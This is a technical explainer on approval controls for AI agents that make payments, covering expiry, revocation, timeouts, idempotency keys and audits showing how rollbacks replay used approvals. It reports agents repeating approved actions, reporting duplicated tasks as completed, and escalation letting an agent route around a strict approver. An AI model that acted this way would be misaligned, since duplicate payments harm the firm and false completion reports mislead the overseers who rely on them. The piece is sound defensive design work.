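The software can mark every affected approval as revoked when such an event happens, or it can check for the event when the agent tries to use an approval. If it only marks approvals, one lost message leaves an approval usable. The software should therefore always rely on the check before the transfer, which already covers the session, the policy version and the approver's authority. Early marking is still worthwhile because it lets the software remove the action from the queue and tell the person that it will not happen.

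**Session end.** An unused approval should expire when the agent's run ends, because it has lost its purpose and a later run should not use it. It should not expire when the approver logs out, since a manager who logs out after approving a payment has not changed their mind. OpenClaw's design applies a similar rule to requests that are still waiting when its central program restarts. It cancels them because the exact commands existed only in the program's memory, but keeps the records for 30 days so that a person who opens an old link can find out what happened.

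**Policy change.** Schrock's approvals include a hash of the policy rules, so they fail after any change to the policy. Even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash and ends every outstanding approval. Separate policy files for payments, deletions and other kinds of action would limit the disruption. A developer could also keep approvals valid when a rule is loosened, but software can't always tell whether a change loosens a rule, and asking for approval again is safer.

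It is better to end a manager's outstanding approvals when they leave the firm or lose access. They may have left because of a fraud, or the firm may have removed their access because somebody stole their phone. Companies don't normally undo a person's decisions when they change jobs, which is a real argument for honouring the approvals. But with a fifteen-minute lifetime, few approvals are outstanding at any moment, and asking somebody else costs a couple of dollars. Standing permissions are harder to end because a whole process may depend on them, so the firm should assign them to a new owner before the old one leaves.

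**Revocation.** The person who approved an action and whoever is responsible for the agent should each be able to withdraw the approval until the action starts. Revocation is immediate if the checker reads the database where the withdrawal is recorded, but it can be slow if the checker reads a stored copy. Bertram describes this problem with access keys in Microsoft's cloud. After an administrator disables a key, the part of the service that enforces the change may keep accepting the key for minutes, and sometimes hours, until its copy of the settings refreshes. Microsoft recommends sending a request with the old key to confirm that the service refuses it, and developers should test revoked approvals the same way. A short approval lifetime also helps, because a fifteen-minute approval may well expire before a slow revocation takes effect.

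Changing the approved material should have the same effect as revoking the approval. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the software tries to tie a script's approval to one particular file. If the file changes before the script runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. The UT Austin lecture goes further and recommends that the software prepare a new action for approval after any such change and never extend the old approval to cover it.

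Once an action has started, revoking the approval can only prevent the remaining steps. For example, it can stop a ten-step repair after step four if the software checks for revocation between steps.

### When nobody answers

El Bruno wrote the share-purchase sample after somebody in an audience asked what happens if the user never replies. The answer was that "silence is not consent". When OpenClaw's developers wrote their design, however, two existing settings could still turn a timed-out request into permission. The design would end this only in the last of five stages, because some users' systems might depend on the old behaviour.

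Developers have three acceptable choices. The software can deny the action, ask again a limited number of times, or pass the request to another person.

Denying a request that nobody approves in time is the simplest choice and the right default. The action doesn't run, and if it is still needed, the agent can prepare a new request with current facts. Privileged Identity Management works this way: after 24 hours without approval, the employee has to submit a new request. But doing nothing can also cause harm. A late payment may incur a fee, and a fault at 2 AM may get worse by morning.

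The software should record a timeout separately from a refusal, because an agent may reasonably ask again later if its request expired but should stop if the manager said no. OpenClaw's design distinguishes expired, denied and cancelled requests, although the command doesn't run in any of these cases.

Asking again helps when the person missed a notification or mistyped the answer. El Bruno's sample allows five attempts of five seconds each, so it denies the request after 25 seconds of silence. An explicit no ends the process at once and applies for the rest of the user's prompt. The sample also limits how often the model can start a new round of requests, because otherwise an agent could keep asking until a tired person agreed.

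A reminder is usually better than a new request. If the firm's software sends a second request for the same transfer while the first is still open, the manager may approve both, and $1,000 may leave the account. A reminder should lead to the original request, with the same identifier and deadline. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours if the workflow is still waiting.

Escalating a request to another approver suits urgent work and cases where a manager is absent. Cloudflare's example escalates to a manager after 24 hours. *Approvals & HITL*, documentation for an agent platform from the IT company T-Systems, describes a deadline for each tool or agent and a notification to backup approvers as the deadline approaches. Notifying them early is better than waiting until the deadline has passed, because they still have time to read the request. Chio lets the developer choose between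 automatic denial and escalation.

But the backup may know less about the payment than the person who didn't answer. Escalation also lets an agent, or an employee directing it, avoid a strict approver by sending the request when that person is away and waiting for somebody more lenient. The firm should name backups in advance, give them the same authority, and show them who has already received the request. The original approver and the backups should all answer the same record, so that two people can't each approve a transfer. OpenClaw's design accepts the first valid answer in one indivisible database step, and anyone who later gives a different answer sees the decision already on record.

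For the $500 transfer, the software could reasonably send a reminder at noon, pass the request to a named backup at 15:00 and deny it at 17:00 if nobody has answered. It should send a destructive action to a backup only if that person can judge it, and otherwise deny it. The UT Austin lecture also recommends that a blocked action return the reason, the current state and a proposed next action that the software has prepared but not run.

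If an organization wants an action to go ahead when nobody replies, such as disconnecting a server during an attack, it should decide this beforehand and write a narrow permission for it. That way a person has agreed to the action, which isn't the case when the system treats a timeout as approval.

If nobody can receive the request, OpenClaw's design denies it immediately, so the agent can report the problem without waiting. Chio keeps the request pending if a notification fails, so a person may still find it on a dashboard. Both are safe, but immediate denial suits an agent with a user present, while a pending request is more useful for overnight work that somebody will review in the morning.

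The approver should also be able to see the deadline. For Copilot Studio agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, Microsoft includes the date and time of the timeout in the email to the reviewer. At the deadline, the software should close the request everywhere it appears. In Power Automate, the workflow fails after 28 days, but the request stays in the approver's list until somebody deletes it. A person can still approve it, but no workflow is left to act on the answer.

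It is riskier to let a workflow act on an answer after its original run has timed out. An archived Microsoft release plan, *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service*, describes workflows that do this. This is useful for approvals that take more than a month, but it also means that approving a month-old request starts a real action. Such a workflow should check the current facts before acting and, if anything relevant has changed, send the person a new request.

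## Retries, crashes and fresh tokens

A short lifetime does little to stop semantic replay, because an agent that loses the bank's reply may ask again within a minute and get a fresh token for a payment that has already happened. If the agent gives up instead, the supplier might go unpaid, because the agent can't tell a lost reply from a transfer that never reached the bank. Preventing a second payment requires a lasting record of the person's decision and some cooperation from the bank.

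### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how common such repeats are by giving 282 high-risk actions, including payments, messages and changes to login credentials, to agents built on three families of language models. They simulated four uncertain outcomes for each action and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. In 4,036 of them (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again.

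| What happened to the first attempt | Runs in which the agent proposed it again |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

The rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the three model families. A comparison system that tracked only individual tokens rejected every used token but issued a new one for every repeated request.

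These figures count repeated requests, not second payments. Agents do much better when they can check what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests on six simulated services, including billing and email, and counted actual duplicates. After a lost confirmation, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of tests, because they nearly always looked up the result before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Every task ended with a sentence asking the agent to do everything exactly once, and this helped. When Li removed the sentence, duplicates rose from 4% to 7% for the stronger models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones, on faults where a lookup could show whether the action had gone through.

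The 58% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a current model that can read the firm's bank statement. But the same strong models duplicated 56% of actions when the first request was still on its way, and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In 90% of the tests that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading its report would have little reason to look further.

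### One record for each decision

Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, a layer of software that limits how often an agent can use a decision the person has already made. It rests on a definition of what the person approved, which they call the authorization instance:

α = (σ, e, b)

- σ is the action, made up of the person it is done for, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects.
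- e is the confirmation event, the particular occasion on which the person said yes.
- b is the use budget.

For the firm, σ is the $500 transfer to the supplier's account for invoice INV-117, e is the finance manager's approval at 09:00 on Monday, and b is one. The definition leaves out the token, the agent's session and the policy version. CapLease stores the session and version alongside the instance, as limits on where the agent may use the approval. If they were part of α, an agent that restarted in a new session would appear to have a new authorization for another payment.

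A sound system keeps three counts within the budget:

uses issued ≤ b, uses admitted ≤ b, effects ≤ b

Uses issued are those the approving system has made available, uses admitted are those it has allowed to start, and effects are the payments the bank has made. With a budget of one, a system that issues two uses breaks the bound on uses issued, even if the agent never takes up the second use. If two workers pass the check, they break the bound on uses admitted. A single worker that sends its transfer to the bank twice may break only the bound on effects.

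To enforce the first bound, CapLease's database can hold only one record for each pair of action and confirmation event, so a repeated request gets the existing record. If the agent hands the payment to a helper, CapLease reserves the use for the helper, so the agent and the helper can't both pay.

The rule fails if one confirmation gets two identifiers. Suppose the manager's phone sends the same yes twice over a poor connection and the server stores it as two events. The database would then accept two records, and the firm could pay twice. Xu and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. A developer can prevent it by taking the identifier from the approval request, which exists before the person answers, instead of generating one when the answer arrives.

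CapLease also relies on other software to judge whether the action was authorized in the first place. Besides the mislabelled tools that made 97% of test cases unsafe, Xu and colleagues tried treating text from outside sources as if the user had written it. That made 9,020 of 9,584 cases unsafe (94%). Leaving out the organization's policy rules made only 141 cases unsafe.

### Issued, Prepared and Committed

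An approval marked simply as consumed gives no clue about whether the payment followed. CapLease therefore takes each permitted use through three states:

1. **Issued.** The system has stored the approval record, and the agent may use it.
2. **Prepared.** The software checks the token, the agent's identity, the expiry time, the action and the policy version. It then changes Issued to Prepared in one indivisible step, which also creates an idempotency key for the payment.
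3. **Committed.** The software sends the transfer with the key. The bank returns a receipt containing the same key, and once the software has checked it, the use becomes Committed.

CapLease computes the key from the approval record:

k = H(record identifier ‖ slot number ‖ tool)

H is a hash function, and the slot number identifies which permitted use this is. For the firm, k is a hash of apr-2041, slot 1 and the transfer tool. The software can recompute k after a crash and get the same result.

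The table shows what happens to the $500 transfer after a crash at each point. The last column shows how many payments the firm makes in total if recovery retries the transfer and the bank ignores the key.

| When the software crashes | State it finds afterwards | What recovery does | Payments if the bank ignores the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it stores the record | No record | Creates the record from the manager's confirmation | One |
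| After it stores the record | Issued | Returns the same record, and the agent carries on | One |
| After preparing, before the transfer leaves | Prepared | Sends the transfer with the key, and the bank pays for the first time | One |
| After the bank pays, before the reply arrives | Prepared | Sends the transfer with the same key, and the bank returns the earlier receipt | Two |
| After the reply arrives, before the software records it | Prepared | Sends the transfer with the same key, and the bank returns the earlier receipt | Two |
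| After it records the receipt | Committed | Refuses to pay again | One |

In the three middle rows, the firm's records look the same, although the bank has paid in two of them. Only the bank can tell these cases apart, so the limit on how many times an approval takes effect depends on the bank. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by testing a service that ignored the key, and duplicates reappeared. CapLease still admitted only one use, but the service acted on it twice.

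The researchers killed and restarted the software in 12,000 schedules covering twelve failure points, using a service that honoured the key. No used approval became usable again, no run exceeded its budget, and the service never acted twice. CapLease also still allowed legitimate actions. In tests with budgets of one, two, five and ten, the full budget could be used in all 1,128 legitimate combinations of action and budget. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the time a bank transfer takes.

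A refusal should come with a reason. In a separate test on 100 tasks under attack, agents that got a structured explanation of each refusal safely completed 37 tasks, compared with 9 for agents that did not. Guiding them to replan based on the explanation raised the number to 55.

CapLease checks the expiry time before a use becomes Prepared, but its recovery procedure doesn't check it again. If the firm's software prepares the payment at 09:14 on Monday, crashes before sending it and restarts on Thursday, it will send the payment then, even if the approval has expired. Recovery should therefore include a second expiry check. If the approval has expired, the software should check what happened to the first attempt before sending anything.

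### What the receiving service has to do

Many payment services already accept idempotency keys, although they differ in the details. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), an IETF draft, sets out common behaviour for web services. The first time a service sees a key, it processes the request normally. If the key arrives again after the request has finished, the service returns a consistent result without repeating the work. If the first request is still running, it returns a conflict error, and the client should wait. It also returns an error if the same key arrives with different contents, so the agent can't reuse the key of a $500 payment for one of $5,000.

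An agent that looks up the first payment before retrying still needs the key, because the lookup can come too early. Suppose the agent sends the transfer at 09:01:00 and gets no answer. At 09:01:30 the bank's list shows no payment, so the agent sends the transfer again. But the first request was still queued at the bank. It goes through at 09:02:30, so the supplier is paid twice and has $1,000 in total.

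Li proves that no amount of checking fully solves this. Li considers a service without keys and an agent that always finishes the job within time T of a timeout if the first request was lost. Let λ be the delay before a completed payment appears in the bank's list. If the first request takes effect more than T + λ after the timeout, the agent sees the same things until it retries as it would if the request had been lost. It must therefore retry in both cases, and it pays twice when the first request was only delayed.

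The proof doesn't apply if the bank guarantees a maximum delay, because the agent can wait that long before it looks. When Li delayed requests by 90 seconds and the agent waited 120 seconds before checking, 99% of tests ended with every action done exactly once. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, the figure was only 84%, even with an hour's wait. With a key, the agent doesn't need to wait, because a late first request and its retry carry the same key and the service acts only on whichever arrives first.

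In Li's simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of non-repeatable action accepted a key. When Li made all eleven accept one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. Adding "-retry1" to the end of the key, for example, made the retry look like a new payment.

Software, not the language model, should therefore create and keep the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a model's choice of key can depend on how an alternative is labelled. When GPT-5.6 Luna was offered a valid key and an extra one, it reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions if the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 if the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time, but a payment shouldn't depend on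 which model the firm uses.

The software also has to keep the key through a restart. In its documentation, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells developers of long-running workflows to generate the key inside a step whose result the system saves. If they generate it elsewhere, the program produces a different key when it replays the workflow after a crash. In Li's tests, the share with exactly-once results fell from 72% to 50% when a client library silently retried failed calls without keys.

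Services keep keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its programming interface and has a 30-day window in the second. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. If the firm's software crashes on Monday and retries on Thursday, a service with a 24-hour window may have deleted the key and may treat the retry as a new payment. Stripe advises developers who still have no answer after 24 hours to find out what happened rather than retry with the old key or a new one. The approval record should store the time of the first attempt so that the software can stop retrying before the window closes.

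Some services ignore keys. Jena and colleagues let a client attach a key to any request, but warn that without prior knowledge the client can't assume the service will respect it. A developer should confirm, in the service's documentation and with a test payment, that repeating a request with the same key has no further effect.

### When nobody knows whether the payment happened

Preventing duplicates doesn't by itself tell the firm whether it has paid the supplier. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), Song Xu, a different researcher from the group behind CapLease, separated the two problems by crashing a small agent system and removing its safeguards one at a time. The complete system produced no repeated actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while each of three simpler systems produced 117. Without the step that checks with the receiving service what happened, the system still produced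 no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where it crashed after the action, it could not establish whether the action had taken place.

The complete system processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which hardly matters for payments that a person approves one at a time. It also marked an action as finished only after saving a record of the evidence, so when Song Xu made that save fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. These matter more than the lost speed because somebody has to look into them.

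In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four methods of recovering a simulated refund. They ran each method on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and on Temporal's workflow software. One version of the refund service recognized repeated keys for a limited time, another let callers look up past refunds but didn't recognize keys, and a third did neither. They tested each version with 14 sequences of events, such as a lost reply followed by a withdrawn permission, making 42 tests per method on each framework. A method passed a test if it followed the safety rules, even if it refused the refund or left the outcome unresolved.

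| Recovery method | Tests passed | Refunds correctly completed | Outcomes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with a new key, relying on the old permission | 30 of 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Check that the permission still holds, then resend with a new key | 36 of 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Resend with the same key | 31 of 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Look up the first attempt and never resend | 42 of 42 | 21 | 6 |

The results were identical on both frameworks, unsurprisingly, since the recovery code was the same. Keeping the same key did poorly because some services had deleted their record of it or never supported it, and because doing so could send a refund after somebody had withdrawn permission. The counts depend on the sequences Marla and Bhatnagar chose, so they don't estimate how often each method would fail in practice. They do show that a key alone is not enough when the service's support for it is limited.

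The last method gets its perfect score partly by leaving six cases unresolved. In those cases the software keeps the refund's budget reserved, because an empty lookup doesn't prove that the first request will never go through. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) adopts the same principle and doesn't allow a timeout or a missing receipt to release a reservation. Holding a reservation indefinitely delays the work but can't cause a second payment.

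Sometimes the firm has to pay again because the first attempt failed. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) allows a replacement only if the service certifies that the first request had no effect and the system puts up a delivery fence, which makes the service refuse that request if it arrives later. Cancelling a numbered Ethereum transaction by using up its number has much the same effect. Giving the replacement its own idempotency key is no substitute, because the service then treats the requests as two unrelated payments and may carry out both.

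Tong and colleagues tried this on two outside services, Stripe and the email service Resend. They ran 40 tests in which they closed off the first request before sending its replacement, and 30 in which a Stripe payment's confirmation and cancellation overlapped. None produced a duplicate. If a service offers neither reliable keys nor a joint transaction with the approval system, their design keeps an uncertain payment on record and allows no automatic retry or replacement.

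Somebody then has to ask the bank. Li's results suggest that agents are more willing to seek help when they can't check an action's outcome. The strongest models duplicated 13% of non-repeatable actions when they had no lookup, compared with 28% to 31% when a lookup was available. Without a lookup, they turned to a human operator in 87% of cases. When they had one, they trusted its result, although it could miss a delayed request. A safety layer advertised as verifying before any retry made one model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. It asked for help in 3% of late-request tests instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The approving system should show an unresolved payment as "outcome unknown" to both the agent and the manager, and should not suggest that it can determine the outcome unless it can.

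### Withdrawing an approval during a retry

Suppose the manager withdraws the approval at 09:02, while the outcome of the 09:01 attempt is still unknown. In CapLease, revocation and preparation both change the same database record, so one must come first. Revocation stops the payment from starting only if it comes before preparation; otherwise it is too late, and recovery continues with the existing key. Xu and colleagues raced the two operations 28,200 times across CapLease and a comparison design, and found no payment that started after a successful revocation.

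Tong and colleagues set a similar cutoff. Once their system has durably recorded that it is submitting a request, revoking the approval prevents further use of it but doesn't recall the request.

Marla and Bhatnagar are stricter. In their tests, the software may resend a request only if the permission is still valid, though it may always look up the result of the first attempt. They acknowledge that some systems let software resend a request already under way, and that their rule shouldn't be used to condemn those systems.

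The difference matters when the first request never reached the bank. CapLease would then make the payment for the first time after the manager had withdrawn approval. That may be technically consistent, but it's hard to defend to the manager. For payments and deletions, the stricter rule is better. The software should look up the first attempt, send nothing more, and tell the manager that the withdrawal may have come too late.

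### Ledgers, signed tokens and other defenses

CapLease gives the agent a signed token that lists the action, the budget and the expiry time. Xu and colleagues built a second version, Server Ledger, to find out whether the token mattered. It keeps the same record in the same states but gives the agent only an authenticated reference to it. They tested both versions in eleven ways, including eight workers competing for one approval, theft of an unused token, and delegation through two helpers. Neither version failed for any of the 282 actions.

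The stored record provides the protection, whatever form the token takes. A firm with one approving system can use a database table and a random identifier. A signed token is useful when a separate service needs to read the terms of the approval, but that service must still check the record before it pays.

Xu and colleagues also ran other published defenses through 282 scripted workflows, each containing four kinds of failure. The table shows how often each defense let these failures through.

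| Defense | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | Fresh token for the same decision | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent restricts which tools an agent may use, PACT traces where each detail of a call came from, and AIRGuard checks authority just before the action. None of them was meant to count uses, so the 100% figures reflect a task they leave to other software. CapLease has the opposite weakness, because it let every unauthorized first action through when it ran without a separate authority check.

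SUDP comes closer to CapLease. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed it to keep passwords and access keys away from agents. A program called the custodian holds the firm's bank credentials. When the agent proposes a transfer, the custodian sends the manager's device the details and a random value that works once and lasts only minutes. The device signs

β = H(label ‖ random value ‖ H(operation))

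and the custodian consumes the random value, checks the signature and makes the transfer itself. The signed operation includes an expiry time and a use budget, which may be one, a larger number or unlimited.

Xu and colleagues found that SUDP blocked a second use of the same signed grant but issued a fresh grant under the same confirmation when the agent asked again. However, in the protocol as Yu and colleagues describe it, every grant requires a new signature from whoever authorizes the action. A manager who signs with a passkey would have to approve a second time. The protocol also allows another agent to be the authorizer, and software that signs automatically could easily approve the same payment twice. The 100% result is therefore a fair warning about automatic signing, but it overstates the danger when a person signs each time.

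A second prompt doesn't entirely remove the danger, because a manager who sees the same $500 transfer at 09:02 may assume that the first one failed and sign again. The prompt should show that the manager approved an identical transfer at 09:00 and that its outcome is unknown.

### Recognizing a repeat without merging separate payments

The uniqueness rule works only if the system can recognize a repeated action. A fixed text format removes differences in spacing and order, but it doesn't show that a saved nickname and an account number refer to the same account. Each tool needs its own rules for recognizing such matches. Where the meaning remains unclear, Xu and colleagues reject the call.

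They tested such rules on 27 high-risk tools, using 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules cut the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%, or from about 45 pairs to three. The rules never treated two different actions as the same, but with only 324 pairs to test this, the true rate of that error could still be almost 1%, even if the pairs are typical of real calls.

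That second kind of error matters because a person may want two payments that look identical. Suppose the firm places two identical orders with the supplier, each needing a $500 deposit, and neither has an invoice number yet. For retries by agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request. Every retry would then have the same key, but so would both deposits if they were part of one workflow. The bank would pay the first deposit and return the first receipt again for the second, and the agent would report that it had paid both.

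Amazon's engineers faced this problem when customers started virtual servers. Malcolm Featonby discusses it in an article that AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2021) announced. In a passage that a reader copied into notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, he points out that a customer may want two identical servers. Amazon therefore prefers to have callers give each intended request a unique identifier, and to treat only requests with the same identifier as duplicates.

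CapLease separates the two deposits because its key depends on the approval record, not on the contents of the payment. If the manager approves them one at a time, each has its own confirmation event and record. If the manager approves both at once, the record has a budget of two, and each deposit uses its own slot. An invoice or order number in the approved text helps the manager tell the payments apart.

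The approving system still has to decide whether a new request is a retry or an additional payment. The agent's software should give each planned payment an identifier before the first attempt and use it for every retry. A request with a new identifier should always need a new approval, or an agent could get a second payment by relabelling a retry. If a request arrives without an identifier while an identical payment is unresolved, the system should ask the manager whether this is an additional payment.

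The software should also detect when the bank has merged two payments by mistake. Stripe marks a repeated response with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true". This header is expected on a retry, but if it appears on the first attempt at the second deposit, the supplier has received only one deposit.

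## Pausing, resuming and rolling back in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks, ready-made software for building agents, save a copy of an agent's run when the agent stops for approval. Restoring an old copy can repeat everything the agent did after the copy was saved, including a payment, whereas a retry repeats only one request. Many frameworks store the person's approval in the saved run, so loading an earlier copy can make a used approval look unused.

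### How a framework pauses a run

Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* describes agents that work in the background and pause several times, such as one that handles an invoice dispute and waits for the vendor's reply. The program may not stay in memory that long, so the framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run that includes the conversation, earlier tool results, the pending tool call and the run's place in the workflow. When the person answers, the application loads the checkpoint, adds the answer and resumes the run.

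Frameworks differ in where a run resumes after a pause. LangGraph divides a run into nodes, which are separate pieces of code. According to its maker, LangChain, LangGraph restarts the whole node that contained the pause, so everything the node did before the pause happens again. If the node emails a supplier that a payment is coming and then asks a manager for approval, the supplier gets a second email when the manager answers. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

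In a forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that splitting nodes this way felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that LangGraph sets when a node resumes, but LangGraph also sets it during ordinary retries, so code can't reliably use it to tell the two apart.

### Why an old copy brings back a used approval

*Approve What, Exactly?* found that agent runtimes, the programs that carry out an agent's steps, store approvals as unsigned true-or-false values or flags in the saved run. Without a signature, nobody can check later whether the approver or somebody else with access to the storage recorded an approval.

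In OpenAI's toolkit, the software looks for a stored decision on a tool call before it asks anyone. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of its guide to human approval, explains that if the software finds a decision for that call's identifier, it continues without a prompt. This is sensible in normal use, since otherwise the manager might have to answer again after every restart. It becomes dangerous when several copies of the same run exist:

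| Saved copy | Time | State of the $500 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 09:00 | Waiting for approval |
| Second | 09:01 | Approved but not yet run |
| Third | 09:02 | Finished, approval used |

If a later step fails at 09:05 and an engineer restores the copy from 09:01, that copy shows the transfer as approved but not yet run, so the framework pays another $500. Only the copy from 09:02 records that the agent has already used the approval, and the framework is no longer reading it.

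Restoring a run from an earlier checkpoint is an ordinary feature of agent frameworks. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation shows developers how to return a run to a checkpoint or start a new run from it. The checkpoints include pending requests and the responses to them. If a checkpoint is saved after a manager approves a payment to a supplier but before the payment is made, two new runs started from it could each pay the supplier, even though nobody has rolled anything back.

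Microsoft also tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as trusted, private infrastructure and never to load a checkpoint that somebody may have altered. This protects against forged checkpoints but not against the reuse of genuine old ones. Signing each checkpoint would not prevent reuse either, because the signature on the 09:01 copy would still be valid at 09:05.

### An audit of ten runtimes

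In October 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?* reported an audit of how ten runtimes handle approval. The researchers wrote one test program for each runtime and ran it in its own isolated environment. They replaced the language model with a stub, a stand-in that needs no network connection, so the results reflect the software and not a model's choices. They tried to reuse an approval in three ways:

- **Same-call replay:** presenting the approval again for the call that had already used it.
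- **Rollback:** restoring an earlier state of the run and then replaying the approval.
- **Cross-call replay:** presenting an approval given for one call with a different call.

A runtime was rated partial if it used an approval only once in normal operation but executed the action twice after a rollback. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two rows because the researchers examined both their general way of asking a person for input and their specific approval gate.

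| Runtime | Version | Single use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Partial | An earlier saved run still holds the unused approval |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Partial | An earlier checkpoint brings the approval back |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partial | Earlier session data bring the approval back |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | Partial | An earlier copy of the run brings the approval back |
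| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Partial | The application supplies the message history, and can supply an old one |
| OpenClaw | 2026.10.3 | Partial | Judged from its released code, without running it |
| CrewAI, tool-call gate | 1.15.27 | Pass | Asks again for every call |
| AutoGen, code-execution gate | 0.7.5 | Pass | Asks again for every call |
| CrewAI, general input | 1.15.27 | Not applicable | No single-use approval to test |
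| AutoGen, general input | 0.7.5 | Not applicable | No single-use approval to test |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Not applicable | No single-use approval to test |
| smolagents | 1.26.0 | Not applicable | No built-in approval |

The first five partial results have the same cause. The approval has no nonce or expiry time of its own, and only the run's state records that the agent has used it, so a rollback erases that record. Tying the approval to the exact action doesn't prevent this reuse. The OpenAI toolkit passed the audit's separate test for that tie because it won't resume a run if the details of the call have changed. After a rollback the details are the same, so the check succeeds and the tool runs again.

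The two gates that passed store no approval for later calls, so a rollback cannot restore one. If an engineer restores an old copy of the run, the gate prompts the manager again. This is safer than paying without asking, as long as the prompt shows the earlier transfer and whether it went through.

In Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, presenting the same approval again executed the action a second time. Version 3.1.3 executed it only once, but rollback still caused a second execution. In all three versions, a caller could also use the documented method for resuming a run remotely to change an action's details after approval. Checking an action digest would prevent such changes. A developer who upgraded and repeated only the simplest test, presenting the same approval again, could wrongly conclude that Agno had fixed all three problems.

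Agno's *Render autonomous team tasks in real time with structured streaming events* (2026) announced in March that only authorized users could continue runs paused for approval. Agno's *User Confirmation* also says developers' applications must check whether the caller may access the session. These checks block unauthorized users, but an engineer who restores the wrong copy normally has permission to do so.

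OpenClaw's main loop needs a live model, so the researchers only read its code, which makes that result weaker evidence than the others. They wrote manual test procedures for three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them. Microsoft Agent Framework was not among the ten audited either, although its documentation describes the conditions that caused problems in other frameworks.

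The results also describe each runtime's default behavior and don't measure how often rollbacks cause duplicate payments in practice. The researchers point out that a team can close several of the gaps by storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume runs.

### Other failures on resume

A resumed run can also act on a decision that no longer holds, even if it acts only once. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Agno 3.1.12 with simulated banking tools and three language models. In one group of tests, the approval allowed a transfer only if a certain reserve would remain in the account. Another authorized payment went through before the run resumed, so the transfer would break that condition. With each model, all four approved transfers ran anyway.

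In another group, the person used the text sent when resuming the run to withdraw an approved transfer and approve a different one. Agno executed the old transfer before it processed the new text, again in all four approved cases with each model. Writing "don't pay that" in the conversation did not change the stored approval. A withdrawal therefore has to go to the approving system, which can mark the record as revoked before the run continues.

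Deng and colleagues also found that CrewAI 1.15.37 skipped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause in workflows with parallel branches or routing steps. It had saved each approval but no longer treated the approved step as pending. When the researchers fixed this, all 672 actions ran. The tests repeat a small set of tasks, so the 50% rate doesn't predict how often real workflows would fail.

Google ADK 2.14.0 had a similar fault with two approvals at once. In each of three test tasks, the agent proposed two order cancellations. When one reply approved both, only one cancellation ran, in every task and with every model. Both ran when they were approved in separate replies.

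When an approved action doesn't run, engineers have a reason to roll back, which can repeat actions that did run. Suppose a manager approves two $500 transfers to different suppliers and only the first goes through. An engineer who restores an earlier checkpoint to recover the second may pay the first supplier twice. Rolling back is safe only if a system outside the run records which approvals the agent has used.

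Some workflows resume without checking what the person decided. Deng and colleagues examined 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n and found four that carried out the action after the person chose "reject". Three, including one that published a social media post, never checked the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in the status field. The tool has to check the decision itself, because a reply alone does not authorize the action.

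### Time limits, storage and repeated steps

The guides to pausing and resuming for the four frameworks below leave approval expiry to the developer. The frameworks differ in what can run again.

| Framework | Limit on waiting | Where the paused run is kept | What can run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | None given | Wherever the application stores it | A call whose approval is in an older saved run |
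| LangGraph | None; waits indefinitely | The developer's chosen checkpoint store | The whole node that contained the pause |
| Google ADK | None given | A session service | Any tool that had not returned a result |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | None given | Memory, local disk or a cloud database | Every step after the restored checkpoint |

How long a paused run remains available depends mainly on where it is stored. A copy in memory disappears when the program stops, but one in a database may stay there until somebody deletes it. Deleting old runs saves space and removes approvals that nobody should use again. A cleanup schedule is still a poor substitute for an expiry time, because a monthly cleanup, for example, would leave some approvals usable for weeks.

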